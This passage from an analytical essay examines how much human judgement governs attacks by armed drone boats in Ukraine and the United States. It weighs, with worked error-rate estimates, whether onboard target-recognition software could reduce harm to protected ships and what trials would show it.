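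A commander who approved an attack 19 hours earlier knows much less about the ships now at the target. A new operator may have taken over since then, and needs to know why a particular ship is a lawful target and what would make it stop being one. If a second team near the target steers the last stretch, as Russia alleges without proof happened at Benghazi, the first team also has to pass on that knowledge, which a working video link alone does not provide.

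Newer boats will stay out longer. *Ukraine's Newest USV Is A Super Sized Mothership Packed With Anti-Drone Interceptors* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the Magura MV11, which can operate in the open ocean for days and launch interceptors against drones. On a mission that long, a commander can hardly treat the order to sail as approval for each shot. The operators would need up-to-date information and a new decision for every engagement, or narrow limits on what the boat may fire at between decisions.

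### The US Navy and other forces

The United States first used attack boats in combat on 12 July 2026, when three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. *US deploys autonomous 'suicide boats' in combat for first time* (Crissy, 2026) calls the boats autonomous in its headline. In a statement quoted in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), the military called them "one-way attack surface drones" and did not say who controlled the final run.

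CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* (2026) attributes the account of the attack to the military, which also released a 25-second video. The video includes a view from above and pictures from one boat's final approach. The boat sent those pictures before it exploded, so at least one boat was still transmitting near the end, but that does not establish that anyone was steering it or could have turned it away. D'Urso writes that the boats approached "independently", which may mean without an operator or apart from one another.

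The lack of detail is less serious because the target was a maintenance facility, which does not move. A commander can identify such a target days ahead, and a boat can reach it by navigation alone, much as a cruise missile would. People could therefore have exercised most of the necessary judgement before launch, though they would still have needed to consider who might be on the quay and what other vessels might cross the boats' path.

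American tests a year earlier showed that the technology was still far from reliable. Reuters reported that during a naval test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into its side, jumped over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea Technologies and Saronic, which also makes the Corsair. In a separate test weeks before, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) blames software problems, communication failures and human error. None of these accidents involved choosing a target, but they show that a boat can hit the wrong vessel because of a navigation fault, which better ship recognition would not necessarily prevent.

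The US Navy has also begun to use larger uncrewed vessels outside trials. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the first deployment of a medium-sized vessel in October. The deployment alone does not show who would decide to attack. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, but nobody has published what that means for these boats, including the number of operators, the time limits or what happens after a lost link. According to TSN's summary of the New York Times report, US forces used Corsairs that summer to rescue the crew of a downed helicopter, which qualifies the usual view that attack boats are useless to survivors.

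There is less evidence about other forces. TSN cites an attack on a Saudi frigate by Yemen's Houthis almost ten years ago as an early example of a remotely controlled drone boat. Operators or aerial drones oversee Russia's boats, and no reliable public account describes a Russian boat choosing its own target. Defence officials in other countries are studying Ukraine's methods and buying its technology. iPress reports that the Magura's manufacturer has agreed to joint production in the United States, and that Japan and countries in northern Europe, the Baltic region and the Gulf have asked to buy or build Ukrainian boats.

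Ukraine also plans to give partners controlled access to its battlefield data so they can train their own systems, as Kasapoğlu explains. Navies with very different rules on human control may therefore end up with similar boats and software. A navy that buys the boat will still have to decide how many operators the boat needs and what it should do when its link to them fails.

### Could software make fewer mistakes than a jammed boat?

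Supporters of onboard recognition can argue that it protects civilians. A remotely controlled boat that loses its link and keeps going will hit whatever is in its path. If software could recognise a ferry in the last mile and turn the boat away, the passengers would be safer than if they depended on an operator whose link had been jammed. Operators also make mistakes, especially when the picture is frozen or blurred.

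The risk of lost links is a good argument for software that can only call off an attack. Suppose 100 boats lose their links, and five of them each have a different protected ship in their path. Without the software, they hit all five ships. If the software recognises four of the ships and turns those boats away, only one is hit. The software may also spare some lawful targets by mistake, but that is a military disadvantage.

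The argument is weaker for software that may choose another target. Suppose the four boats that turned away search for other targets, and each passes 20 protected ships. If the software wrongly attacks 2 percent of the protected ships it meets, each boat has about a one in three chance of hitting one, so the four would hit about 1.3 more on average. The total would still be lower than for blind boats, but more than twice as high as for boats that could only call off an attack. In busier waters, most of the benefit could disappear.

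Comparing the software only with a blind boat also favours the software. A navy can design its boats to stop, turn away or sink when they lose contact, and the software should have to do better than those boats too. That comparison would have to include the danger from boats that drift afterwards.

Supporting the argument would require trials that cut the link at the same distances and in the same conditions for every type of boat. An operator with a degraded picture could control the boat in half the runs, and software could control it in the rest. The testers would need real ferries, fishing boats and merchant ships, or good stand-ins, and should include fog, darkness and vessels missing from the training images. They should publish the errors for each type of ship and record how often the software could not identify a ship and what the boat then did.

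Such trials would have to be large. If software makes no mistakes in a series of independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly three divided by the number of tests. It would take about 300 runs without a mistake to show an error rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1 percent. A few videos of successful runs cannot establish error rates that low, particularly when the navy that released them could leave out the failures.

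Ukraine probably has the best data for a first comparison between software and human operators. The Group 13 commander spoke of a "huge amount" of operational data for training AI models. Engineers could replay old recordings, stop them at the moment the link failed, and check the software's choices against what the ship turned out to be. Replays would not show how a boat behaves when its own decision changes its course, so sea trials would still be needed. But if the software mistook protected ships for targets more often than operators did with the same pictures, it would be hard to justify letting it finish an attack.
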